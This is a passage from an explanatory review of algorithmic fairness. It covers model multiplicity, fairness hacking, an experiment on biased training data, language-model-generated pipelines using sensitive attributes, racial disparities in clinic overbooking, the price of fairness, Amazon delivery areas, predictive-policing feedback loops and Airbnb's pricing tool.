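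Simson and colleagues applied this to a model that uses census data to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They varied nine decisions, including which features and racial groups to leave out of the training data, how to group ages and incomes, which kind of model to use and where to set the cutoff. This gave 61,440 combinations. For each one, they calculated the largest gap between any two racial groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate, the two components of equalized odds. A value of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the largest possible gap.

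The results covered the entire range from 0 to 1. Most of the models had similar F1 scores, a measure of performance that weighs false alarms against missed cases. The correlation between F1 score and the racial gap was only 0.15, so a developer who chose among these models by F1 score would have learned almost nothing about their disparities.

The most influential decision was how to divide the records into training and test sets, which explained 37.5% of the variation in the gap. The interaction between this decision and the choice of cutoff explained another 31.3%. For example, a cutoff that selected the most extreme tenth of scores produced the least fair models under one way of dividing the records and, on average, the fairest under the others. An analyst who tested the two decisions separately would have missed this interaction.

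These figures probably exaggerate what would happen with larger groups. The smallest racial category contained about one record in 10,000, and the measure depends on the two groups that are furthest apart. If a test set contains only one or two insured people from a category, a single wrong prediction can push the measure close to 1. How the records were split may matter so much partly because it determines which of these few people are in the test set. Repeating the analysis with five random splits gave much the same overall pattern, but that would not remove the problem of tiny groups.

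### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If many models are about equally accurate, a company can look for one with smaller disparities. It trains a large number of candidates, discards those that perform too poorly for its purposes, and picks the one with the smallest disparities from the rest. Under American disparate-impact law, a company whose model has unequal effects may have to switch to such an alternative if one exists. Black and colleagues point out that this approach is legally attractive because the company uses data on race or sex only to compare finished models, not to train them. Investigators used this approach to look for an alternative to the American company Upstart's lending model, trying different sets of features.

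How much accuracy a company must give up is still a matter of judgement. Black and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was no settled rule yet for when two models perform equally well for this purpose. A bank might regard a fall of half a percentage point in accuracy as trivial or serious, depending on how much it lends.

Choosing the model with the smallest measured disparity can also mislead, because that model often did well on the test data partly by chance. Suppose a company tests 100 models, each with a true gap of 10 percentage points in error rates between two groups. With 450 people from each group in the test set and error rates around 30%, each measured gap will typically be off by about 3 points. If these errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be about 2.5 points. The company would believe it had removed three-quarters of the disparity, but the gap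 among the next applicants would still be about 10 points.

In practice the exaggeration is smaller, because candidate models tested on the same people tend to make similar mistakes. But the only reliable check is to measure the chosen model's disparity again on records that weren't used to choose it. That takes a lot of data on small groups. If the analysts keep 100 records for comparing models, as in Suresh and Guttag's example, only about ten will come from a group that makes up a tenth of applicants.

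### Choosing the evaluation that flatters the model

A company can also make a model look fair without changing it. Simson and colleagues evaluated each of their 61,440 models in 28 ways. They compared racial groups separately or combined all minorities into one group, included or left out the smallest groups, and tested on everyone or on a subset such as the residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst results were at least 0.9 apart on the scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). One model scored 0.638 under their standard evaluation and another scored 1, but each scored 0 under some other evaluation.

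Combining groups can hide a disparity because good results for one group cancel out bad results for another. For example, a model might correctly identify 80% of the eligible people in the majority, 95% in one minority and 50% in another. If the first minority has twice as many eligible people as the second, the combined rate for the two is also 80%, which matches the majority even though the two minorities are 45 points apart.

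Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of such choices "fairness hacking", after the practice in science of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. An evaluator could also do this by accident, since testing in a single city or leaving out very small groups can be reasonable when data are scarce. A company could also choose which measure to report. In Guha and colleagues' results, repairing flagged outcomes usually improved equal opportunity but worsened predictive parity almost half the time, so a company could report only the first. The simplest protection is to decide on the groups, measure and test data before seeing any results. An outside reader can also ask the company to report the range of results across all reasonable evaluations.

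### Biased programmers or biased data?

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested the people who choose between options when building a model, whereas the experiments described so far changed only the software and data. About 400 machine-learning engineers used biographical details of the kind found in a job application to predict how well adults would do on a maths test. About 80% of the engineers were taking a university programming course, and the others were freelancers with nearly four years of experience on average. Each engineer trained a model and applied it to the same 20,000 people, which produced 8.2 million predictions.

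The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received representative training data. The second received a skewed sample, which a conference abstract of *Biased Programmers?* (2020) describes as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. The third received the skewed sample and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received both of these and a short, plain guide to correcting for bias. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for accurate predictions. To test for discrimination, they included pairs of imaginary people who were identical except for gender.

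Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more to rewards, which accounted for about a third of the data's benefit. Female and minority engineers, and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers, did not write less biased code than other engineers.

Team composition can still matter. Male engineers tended to make similar errors, so averaging two men's predictions cancelled out little of the error. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions worked better because their errors had less in common.

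The reminder improved accuracy mainly by making predictions less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and overall the engineers given the guide produced worse models than those given only the reminder. A company that gives its developers a guide may therefore gain little unless it also checks that they can use it.

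The experiment is unusually strong evidence about cause, since the engineers did not choose which data they got. But the relative importance of data and programmers depends on how skewed the researchers made the sample. If it had been less skewed, better data would have helped less. The researchers also chose the target, a standardised test that measures the skill fairly directly. Engineers in a company may help choose the target, as the CarCorp team did, and their assumptions could do more harm in that choice.

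### When a language model writes the pipeline

Developers increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, April 2026) tested what such models do when given a prediction task and a list of available features. The tasks came from seven datasets on subjects such as credit, employment, crime and health insurance. Each list mixed ordinary features with sensitive ones, such as race, sex and age, and a few absurd ones, such as favourite colour. The models were instructed to use only useful features.

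A sensitive attribute was, on average, an input in about 88% of the resulting pipelines, compared with about 59% of the time when the researchers asked for simple if-then rules instead. The abstract gives 87.7% and 59.2%, while the main text gives 88.3% and 58.7%, perhaps because the paper counts nine models in some places and ten in others. One passage gives 83.3% for the pipelines, which matches neither.

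The ten models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 30B, GPT-5 Mini and four specialised for code (DeepSeek Coder 33B, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, Qwen3 Coder 30B and CodeGemma 7B). Reported rates ranged from 71.2% for Gemma 3 to 98.6% for CodeGemma. None of the ten is among the strongest models in use at the end of 2026, so the 88% figure is not a reliable estimate for current systems. Bui and colleagues also call for tests of models that reason at length before answering.

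The models used the listed attributes selectively. Llama 3.3 included 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of the absurd ones. A general instruction to avoid biased code made little difference to the pipelines. Telling the models not to use sensitive attributes helped more, reducing Llama's rate to 57.1%. Naming the forbidden attributes reduced it to 4.2%, although CodeGemma still used them 76.2% of the time. A developer who already knows which attributes to exclude can therefore often get the larger models to leave them out, but the risk is greater for a developer who doesn't think to ask.

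### Is leaving out sensitive attributes the right test?

Bui and colleagues treat including a sensitive attribute as a sign of bias, following the principle of fairness through unawareness. This principle is easy to check and sometimes matches the law, as in lending. In general, though, it is neither sufficient nor necessary for fair results.

Leaving out race and sex is not enough to prevent disparities because other features, such as zip code, can stand in for them, a problem known as redundant encoding. In Simson and colleagues' analysis, the choice to leave out race, sex or both was not, by itself, among the ten most important influences on the racial gap. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the use of such substitutes, so a pipeline could pass their test and still produce large disparities.

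It is not necessary because knowing the group can make predictions fairer, as it would have on the lending platform that overestimated women's risk.

Their 88% therefore measures risk, not harm, as Bui and colleagues partly concede. They did not run the generated code, and the language models had no data from which to learn whether using an attribute would help or hurt any group. Some of the attributes listed as sensitive are also debatable, such as age and region for predicting insurance charges.

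Using a sensitive attribute can be justified, for example to measure or correct disparities. But in a manual check of two samples of 90 pipelines, every pipeline used sensitive attributes as ordinary inputs to improve accuracy, and none had a step to measure or correct disparities. In lending, that alone could break the law. In other fields, the developer would at least need to compare the results for each group, which the generated code did not do.

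### What benchmark datasets leave out

Most of these experiments reuse the same few public datasets, some of which are poor. The most popular, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Simson and colleagues point out that this threshold is arbitrary and strongly affects how accurate the predictions are for certain groups. The documentation for German Credit lists more than 96% of the people as foreign workers, and Guha and colleagues think this is probably a mistake. Biswas and Rajan used five datasets, one of which is for predicting which passengers of the *Titanic* survived.

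The main problem is that a dataset contains little of the business around it, and better data would not solve this. The target is already fixed, so this kind of experiment could not have shown that a hospital should predict illness rather than cost. German Credit covers only people who took credit from a bank, so it has no outcomes for anyone the bank refused. The experiments also leave out the recruiter who overrides a recommendation, the manager with 12 interview slots to fill, and the rejected applicant who takes their business elsewhere. An error on a $500 loan counts the same as one on a mortgage unless the researcher assigns a cost to each.

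Errors in the recorded outcomes can also distort comparisons between models. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, point out that bias in the data carries over into measurements of both fairness and accuracy. A model that corrected for managers' prejudiced ratings would therefore look less accurate when tested against those ratings, and an experiment might appear to show that making the model fairer reduced its accuracy when in fact both had improved.

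For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence that a choice can matter than of how much it matters in a particular company. A company can estimate the effect by running similar experiments on its own records, without training tens of thousands of models. When Simson and colleagues repeated their analysis on random samples of their results, a 1% sample, or about 600 models, was enough to identify the most influential decisions, though not to rank the minor ones.

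## What mathematical models show about schedules, allocations and repeated decisions

The benchmark experiments score each prediction separately, so they don't measure how one person's result affects another's. In a clinic with a fixed number of appointments, for example, giving one patient a good slot leaves a worse one for someone else. Even if the clinic predicts every patient's behaviour accurately, the rule that turns its predictions into a schedule can give one group worse service. Researchers study such rules with mathematical models, which let them calculate the effect of changing one feature of an organisation.

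### A clinic that double-books its last appointment

Suppose a clinic session has four 30-minute appointments and five patients. The three patients in group A each attend with probability 0.9, and the two in group B each attend with probability 0.6. The clinic knows these probabilities exactly. Because at least one patient usually doesn't come, the clinic books one patient into each of the first three appointments and two into the last. If both patients in the last appointment come, the doctor sees them in random order, so one waits 30 minutes and the session overruns by 30 minutes.

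If the two patients attend with probabilities p and q, the expected overtime is 30 × p × q minutes. The table shows the expected overtime for each possible pair, along with the average expected wait of patients who attend.

| Who shares the last appointment | Expected overtime | Average wait, group A | Average wait, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both group B patients | 10.8 minutes | 0 minutes | 9 minutes |
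| One patient from each group | 16.2 minutes | 3 minutes | 6.75 minutes |
| Two group A patients | 24.3 minutes | 9 minutes | 0 minutes |

To minimize overtime, a clinic will double-book the two group B patients. If one of them arrives, the other has a 60% chance of arriving too, in which case each is equally likely to be seen second. The expected wait for a group B patient who arrives is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9 minutes, while group A patients do not wait.

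The clinic would make the same choice if it also cared about patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time. A patient waits 30 minutes if and only if the session overruns by 30 minutes, so the expected total wait equals the expected overtime. The five patients need 117 minutes of treatment on average, and the session lasts 120 minutes plus any overtime, so the doctor's expected idle time is always three minutes more than the expected overtime. Overtime, waiting time and idle time are all lowest on average when the group B patients share a slot.

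A mixed pair cuts the gap in average waits from 9 minutes to 3.75 but raises expected overtime by half. Within that pair, the group B patient still has a longer expected wait (13.5 minutes compared with 9) because the other patient is more likely to turn up. The clinic could close the remaining gap by seeing the group B patient first about 69% of the time, which would add no overtime.

The clinic has this problem only because it must plan before it knows who will come. If all five patients told the clinic that morning whether they were coming, it could give each one who was coming a separate slot, except when all five were coming. All five come 26% of the time, so expected overtime would fall to 7.9 minutes. The clinic could also choose at random who had to wait, since everyone still on the list would be certain to attend.

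### Black patients' waits at a real clinic

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, using data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. Jercich's Healthcare IT News report on the research, *Study*, describes about 40,000 appointments at an outpatient clinic on the East Coast.

Samorani and colleagues examined scheduling systems with two parts. A machine-learning model predicts each patient's probability of attending, and an optimisation then finds the schedule that minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. The resulting schedules put the patients most likely to miss their appointments into double-booked slots or the slots right after them. In experiments using a clinic's data, the researchers estimated that such a system makes Black patients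 wait about 30% longer than others.

A slot right after a double-booked one is undesirable because delays carry over. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two Black patients share the second of four slots and another Black patient has the third. If both patients in the second slot come, one of them has to wait, and so does the patient in the third.

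Moving the double-booked slot can change the gap considerably. If the imaginary clinic double-booked its second appointment instead of its last, a later no-show could let the doctor catch up, and expected overtime would fall from 10.8 to 8.7 minutes. But the group A patients who came next would sometimes wait too, so the expected total wait would rise from 10.8 to 29.3 minutes and the gap between the groups' average waits would shrink from 9 minutes to 2.2. The clinic would prefer this schedule only if it valued the doctor's time far more than the patients'.

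### What it costs to close the gap

Shanklin and colleagues compare four remedies, using results from the earlier study. They measure the efficiency loss against the standard system.

| Scheduling method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard system | About 30% | None |
| Same attendance probability for everyone | 0% | 14% |
| Individual predictions without socio-economic features | 10% | 4% |
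| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Giving every patient the same no-show probability removes the gap by discarding the information that made double-booking efficient. The imaginary clinic would then have to choose its pair of patients at random, which would raise expected overtime to 18.1 minutes. Leaving out features such as zip code, marital status and employment sacrifices less efficiency, but a patient's record of missed appointments still correlates with race.

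The last two methods keep the predictions but change the optimisation objective. The race-aware objective replaces the waiting time of all patients with that of the racial group expected to wait longest. The race-unaware objective uses that of the individual patients expected to wait longest, whatever their race. The two papers share three authors, but their conclusions about the race-unaware approach differ. Samorani and colleagues concluded that it failed to achieve both efficiency and fairness, whereas Shanklin and colleagues write that it largely avoids the trade-off. An 8% gap is much smaller than 30%, but a clinic that can get close to zero for a quarter of the cost has little practical reason to accept it.

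Equal waits reduce efficiency far more in the imaginary clinic, probably because the clinic is tiny and everyone in group B is less likely to attend than everyone in group A. In real clinics, some patients of every race are likely to miss appointments. If one group A patient also attended with probability 0.6, the clinic could pair that patient with one from group B and still expect only 10.8 minutes of overtime. The 1% figure therefore depends on the mix of patients, and a clinic whose groups overlapped less in attendance rates might lose more efficiency.

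### Should a clinic schedule by race?

The case for the race-aware objective begins with why patients miss appointments. Black patients in the United States are more likely to have low incomes, and people with low incomes more often have trouble getting transport or time off work. The researchers, quoted by Jercich, call it "fundamentally unethical to punish black patients" for a lower predicted show rate. Shanklin and colleagues add that the standard system violates widely cited principles of AI ethics, including avoiding harm and treating people justly.

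Critics worry that using race would bring racism back into a process that was supposed to be free of it. Shanklin and colleagues reply that ignoring race helps preserve existing disparities. This is a good answer to the claim that the standard system is neutral, since that system produced a 30% gap. It is less convincing against an objection about fairness to individuals, because the race-aware objective works on group averages. It can help a Black patient with a car and flexible working hours while doing nothing for a white patient who depends on an unreliable bus. The race-unaware objective could help the white patient, though it leaves more of the racial gap in place.

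Reducing one group's waits can lengthen another's. In INFORMS's press release *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), one of the researchers responds to the concern that reliable patients would suffer by calling the method a "win-win-win situation". Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* acknowledges that white patients would have to share in the waiting. In the imaginary clinic, moving from a group B pair to a mixed pair raises one group A patient's expected wait from zero to 9 minutes. This arguably divides the burden more fairly, but it leaves that patient worse off.

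The law on using race in clinic scheduling is less settled than the law for lenders and employers. Shanklin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that health care had no equivalent of the rules on using race in housing, lending and hiring. Federal guidance had discouraged using such data for critical tasks like diagnosis, but they thought scheduling was probably not such a task. However, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits racial discrimination by clinics that take federal money, so those clinics cannot assume that a race-aware schedule is lawful.

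### Newer scheduling models

More detailed predictions can make schedules much more efficient, which gives clinics a stronger reason to use such predictions. *Stochastic Appointment Scheduling with Patient-and-Time-Dependent Probability Distributions* (Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi, 2026) lets each patient's chance of missing an appointment vary with the time of day. Accounting for this reduced expected costs by 67% on average. The model can find the best schedule for sessions of up to 14 patients, and it minimises the usual combination of waiting, idle time and overtime. That objective does not include how waiting is divided between groups, so a clinic using the model would have to check for a gap separately.

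The same study found that personalised reminders could reduce costs by a further 23%, because some patients would tell the clinic in advance that they weren't coming. Reminders might be a better remedy than rearranging the waits, since early notice removes much of the need to double-book. They would help less if the patients who had most trouble attending were also the least likely to answer.

A scheduler can also promise every customer a maximum wait, as in *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024). This requires no data on race, but it doesn't necessarily make waits more equal. In the imaginary clinic, a 20-minute guarantee would rule out double-booking, and a 30-minute guarantee would change nothing because nobody waits longer than that under any of the three pairings.

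### The price of fairness

Operations researchers have a more general way to study what a fair allocation costs. An organisation with a scarce resource can aim for the highest total benefit, or it can follow a rule about how to divide the benefit. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Proportional fairness looks at percentage changes. It selects an allocation with benefits u₁, u₂, … such that, for every other possible allocation v₁, v₂, …,

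Σ (vᵢ − uᵢ)/uᵢ ≤ 0

An allocation is proportionally fair if no change to it can produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. When the parties can trade benefits off smoothly, this is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of their benefits, so a gain of a given size counts for more when it goes to someone who has little.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the price of fairness in 2011 as the proportion of the total benefit that an organisation gives up by following such a rule:

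price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair rule) ÷ highest possible total

Suppose two hospitals share a mobile scanner, and each has 100 patients who need a scan. The scanner has just enough time for all of hospital B's patients. A scan at hospital A takes 0.732 times as long as one at hospital B, so if hospital A scans x patients, hospital B can scan 100 − 0.732x.

| Rule | Scans at hospital A | Scans at hospital B | Total | Price of fairness |
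|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100.0 | 26.8 | 126.8 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 68.3 | 50.0 | 118.3 | 6.7% |
| Max-min fairness | 57.7 | 57.7 | 115.5 | 8.9% |

The figure of 0.732 makes this the worst case for proportional fairness between two parties who could each gain the same amount from having the whole resource. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) proves that the loss in such cases can't exceed 6.7%, improving on the 8.6% limit proved in the 2011 paper.

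A fair allocation can lose much more of the total benefit when one party could gain far more than another. Suppose hospital A had 300 patients and could scan three in the time hospital B needed for one. The highest total would be 300 scans, all at hospital A. Proportional fairness would split the scanner's time equally, giving 150 scans at A and 50 at B, a loss of one-third. Max-min fairness would give each hospital 75 scans, a loss of half. With many parties, the loss can approach the entire benefit when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little.

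These results also depend on whether one chooses to compare the number of scans each party receives or the share of its own maximum. The 2011 paper applied max-min fairness to shares. By that standard, each hospital in the second example should get half of its maximum, so the allocation would again be 150 and 50.

Organ transplantation involves the same difficulty with higher stakes. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, 43,617 people joined the American kidney waiting list in 2021, while surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. Giving kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of healthy life maximises the total years gained, but it disadvantages groups who would gain fewer. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that organisations seldom know how much each person would benefit. Organisations can use a bound on the price of fairness to see how much total benefit could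 be lost, but the actual loss may be far smaller.

### Does fairness have to reduce profit?

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that claims that fairness inherently involves a trade-off depend on four assumptions, which often fail. Many researchers assume there must be a trade-off because a fairness rule limits the decisions a company can make, and the best option on a shorter list can't be better than the best on the full list.

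One condition is that the company's objective has a single best solution. Technically, the objective must be strictly convex, which for a cost means it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Model multiplicity, where several models perform equally well, violates this condition, so a company may be able to choose a fairer model without any loss. In research on predicting people's occupations from online biographies, removing explicit signs of gender narrowed the gap between men and women without changing overall accuracy.

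Another assumption is that the data have no sampling bias. If a company's records contain too few people from some group, the model that looks most profitable on those records may make expensive mistakes once the company uses it on everyone.

The objective must also match what the company wants. A bank that underestimates women's ability to repay turns away profitable customers, and a hospital that predicts cost when it wants to find the sickest patients fails at its own task. Correcting these errors can improve both fairness and performance.

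Finally, the trade-off rests on the assumption that today's decisions don't affect future profits. People who expect unfair treatment may invest less in their skills, and a reputation for unfairness can drive customers away. A model of a single round of decisions leaves out both effects.

This argument shows that a company shouldn't assume a trade-off exists, but not that fairness is usually free. The equally accurate models might all treat some group badly, and a company with poor data may be unable to afford better data. The four assumptions don't guarantee a loss either, since the most profitable decision might already satisfy the fairness rule.

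De-Arteaga and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of injustice. In the first, a system gets a fact about people wrong, as when it underestimates how ill they are. In the second, the system gets the facts right, but those facts result from earlier injustice; their example is Amazon's same-day delivery. Better prediction may fix the first kind but can't be expected to fix the second.

### Same-day delivery

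MIT Technology Review (2016) reported a Bloomberg analysis of where Amazon offered same-day delivery. In cities including Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a neighbourhood with the service. In Boston, the excluded area was Roxbury, where about 59% of residents were Black, according to Boston Magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury*. GeekWire noted that Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had chosen areas by race instead of by Prime membership.

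Suppose a delivery route pays for itself if an area has at least 300 Prime members. One area has 400 and its neighbour has 200. Even with a perfect count, the company will serve the first area and exclude the second. If the second area has fewer members because its residents are poorer, and they are poorer partly because of past discrimination, the decision passes that disadvantage on. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that residents of predominantly Black neighbourhoods already tend to have fewer places to buy fresh food, so they may need delivery more.

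Even an accurate count of current members can be a poor predictor of profit. Same-day delivery makes Prime membership more valuable, so offering it might attract new members. If it raised membership in the second area from 200 to 320, the route would cover its costs. But the company has no record of demand for a service it has never offered there, much as a lender has no record of whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

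Amazon changed its policy in Boston within days of the criticism. Darrow (2016), in *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury*, reported that the company would serve every neighbourhood in the city. This suggests that Amazon could afford to include Roxbury, although it may have been paying to protect its reputation.

In October 2026, Amazon agreed to pay $8.25 million to settle a later dispute in Washington, DC. Brown (2026), in *Amazon to Pay $8.25 Million*, reports that $7.25 million of this will go to customers. The case concerned limits on Prime deliveries in two areas that Hill (2026), in *Amazon To Pay $8.25 Million After Lawsuit Over Prime Deliveries*, describes as majority-Black. However, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) in *DC AG*, the attorney general accuses Amazon of deceiving residents by not informing them. A company could answer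 that charge by disclosing the limits, without changing where it delivers.

### Fair steps that add up to an unfair process

Many decisions pass through several stages, and a small disparity at each can add up. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply to an employer that uses a CV screen, a test and an interview. At each step, 50% of the remaining men pass and 45% of the remaining women. The impact ratio is 0.9 every time, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 1,250 men and only about 911 women receive offers, so the overall ratio is

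0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

which is below 0.8. For a process with three equally uneven steps to satisfy the rule, the ratio at each step would have to be about 0.93.

Multiplying the ratios is always valid if each one covers only the people who reached that step, but the constant ratio of 0.9 is an assumption. If the CV screen held women to a higher standard than men, the women who passed it might do better on the test than the men who did. The ratio for the test could then be above 1, which would offset some of the earlier loss.

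Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied what happens when several systems that are fair separately act together. They concentrated on individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. If d(x, y) is how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, and D is the difference between their chances under the system h, the requirement is

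D(h(x), h(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Suppose two applicants differ by 0.1 on this scale. One is certain to pass each of three steps, and the other passes each with probability 0.9. Each step meets the standard because the applicants' chances of passing it differ by only 0.1. But if the steps are independent, their chances of passing all three are 1 and 0.729, and the difference of 0.271 is almost three times what the standard allows.

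The same thing can happen when a person needs only one success. If three employers each give one applicant a 10% chance of an interview and a similar applicant no chance, each employer meets the standard. The first applicant has a 27% chance of getting at least one interview, and the second still has none.

Systems can also interfere with each other by competing for the same person's attention. Dwork and Ilvento discuss online advertising, where several companies bid for one space on a page. Suppose an employer bids the same amount to show each person a job advertisement, while a shop selling baby products bids more for new parents. If the shop wins the space for 40% of women and 10% of men, the job advertisement reaches 60% of women and 90% of men, even though the employer treated men and women identically and the shop had a good reason to look for parents.

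Dwork and Ilvento show that, conversely, components that seem unfair separately can make up a fair system. For example, a step with an impact ratio of 0.8 followed by one with a ratio of 1.25 gives an overall ratio of 1. Testing each component separately can therefore produce false alarms as well as false reassurance.

### When decisions change the data

In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani mentions the possibility that long waits discourage patients and lead to more missed appointments. To illustrate with an invented effect size, suppose the group B patients in the imaginary clinic would attend with probability 0.69 if they never had to wait, and that each minute of expected waiting lowers this by one percentage point. If the clinic keeps double-booking them, their attendance will settle at 0.6, because double-booking at that attendance rate produces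 an expected wait of 9 minutes, and 0.69 − 0.09 = 0.6. The clinic's prediction of 0.6 would then be accurate, even though its own schedule had caused some of the missed appointments.

The best-known model of a feedback loop concerns police patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) represents a department's crime records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The department draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Districts with more recorded crime therefore get more patrols, which discover more crime.

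Suppose police assign patrols to two districts in proportion to the crimes already recorded in each. Each district starts with ten records, and a patrol discovers a crime 60% of the time in district A and 50% of the time in district B. If patrols were instead assigned in proportion to these discovery rates, they would spend about 55% of their time in A. Leaving chance aside, A will have about 158 records, or 61% of the total, by the time B has 100. When B has 1,000, A will have about 2,500, or 72%. In the long run, A's share approaches 100%, because each patrol in A finds more crime and the extra records then bring more patrols. If the two districts had equal crime rates, A's share would settle at a level that depended largely on which district happened to record more crimes early on.

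The decision rule can strengthen the loop. If the department always sent its patrol to the district with the most records, one extra record at the start would send every later patrol there. The department could never correct the mistake, because it would have nobody in the other district to discover crimes.

Ensign and colleagues show how to break the loop by changing which discoveries enter the records. In effect, a crime should count for less in a district that gets more patrols. If district A gets 80% of patrols and B gets 20%, a department could divide each discovery by its district's share, so that a discovery in A counts as 1.25 and a discovery in B as 5. On average, each patrol would then add 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.6 to A's records and 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 to B's, which matches the true rates. This works only if every district gets some patrols, so it won't help a department that always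 chooses the district with the most records.

Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police go, but Ensign and colleagues found that they don't remove it. They can also introduce another bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people in some areas report crime more readily than in others, so a system based on victims' reports can send too many patrols to some places and too few to others.

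The urn model assumes that crime rates stay the same and that patrols don't deter crime. If patrols did reduce crime in district A, officers there would discover less of it and the loop would slow down. The loop also develops faster when there are more patrols per day. A department with one patrol a day would take about 17 years to reach the 72% share, while a department with 100 would take about two months.

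Fairness rules can have delayed effects. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. If a lender equalises approval rates by accepting more people from one group, and these borrowers have a 70% chance of repaying, their scores will rise by 5 points on average. If they have a 60% chance, their scores will fall by 10 points on average and they will find it harder to borrow next time, even though the lender's approval rates are equal across groups in both cases.

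## What experiments show about people using the predictions

In the mathematical models, an organisation always follows its decision rule. In practice, people choose whether to use a tool and whether to follow its recommendations, and these choices can change who gains and loses in three ways. One group may adopt a useful tool less often than another. Staff may override the tool's recommendations more often for some groups than for others. Or they may follow a recommendation that is biased.

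### Fair scores and uneven overrides

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. A model that is equally accurate for both sexes recommends interviewing 40 men and 40 women, and recruiters then override some of its recommendations.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 40 | 40 |
| Recommended, but rejected by recruiters | 5 | 10 |
| Not recommended, but interviewed anyway | 10 | 5 |
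| Interviewed | 45 | 35 |

The model's recommendations have an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio for interviews is 35 ÷ 45 = 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. An evaluator who checked only how often the recruiters overrode the model would miss the problem, because the recruiters changed 15 decisions in each group. The company also has to record the direction of each override.

Exceptions matter more when the model recommends few people. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and the model again recommended 40 of each. If recruiters also let in 2% of the remaining men and 1% of the remaining women, they would add about 19 men and 10 women.

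Uneven overrides don't always come from prejudice. A recruiter who phones a former employer may learn something that wasn't in the model's data. Because of selective labels, the company often can't tell whether the overrides were justified.

### Airbnb's pricing tool

Airbnb offers hosts a free tool, Smart Pricing, that adjusts a property's nightly price to increase revenue. Shunyuan Zhang, Nitin Mehta, Param Vir Singh and Kannan Srinivasan studied its effect on the racial gap in hosts' earnings in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*. According to the *Web Appendix for Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, they followed 9,396 properties in seven American cities from July 2015 to August 2017. The hosts of 2,118 of them used the tool at some point. Airbnb doesn't publish hosts' race, so the researchers inferred it from profile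 photos with an image classifier that was 92.5% accurate.

Hosts chose whether to use the tool, so adopters may have differed from non-adopters. The researchers therefore compared the changes in the two groups' revenue over the same period. They also estimated each host's probability p of adopting from features of the host, property and neighbourhood, then weighted adopters by 1/p and non-adopters by 1/(1 − p). This makes the two groups alike on the recorded features, but it can't correct for unrecorded ones, such as a host's business sense. Li and colleagues used a similar method when they gave more weight to interviewees of a type that recruiters seldom picked.

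Adopters' prices fell by 5.7% on average and their daily revenue rose by 8.6%. Before the tool, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with comparable properties. Among adopters, this gap shrank by 71.3%. According to Rotman Insights Hub, Black adopters gained $13.92 a night and white adopters gained $5.22.

But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool. Based on the shares in the web appendix, roughly 15% of Black hosts and 24% of white hosts used it. Zhang and colleagues report that the revenue gap across all hosts grew after the tool was introduced, and attribute this to the difference in adoption.

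The published averages do not produce that result on their own. A group's average gain is

average gain = share who adopt × gain per adopter

which comes to about $2 for Black hosts and $1.30 for white hosts, so the overall gap should have narrowed slightly. For it to widen, white hosts would have had to adopt the tool at more than 2.7 times the rate of Black hosts, and they adopted it at about 1.7 times the rate. The gap may have been growing for other reasons. Adopters who cut their prices may also have taken bookings from hosts who didn't, a group that included most Black hosts. In that case the study would overstate the tool's benefits, because it measured adopters' gains against non-adopters' results. The study is firmer evidence that low adoption limited what the tool did for Black hosts than that it made them worse off.

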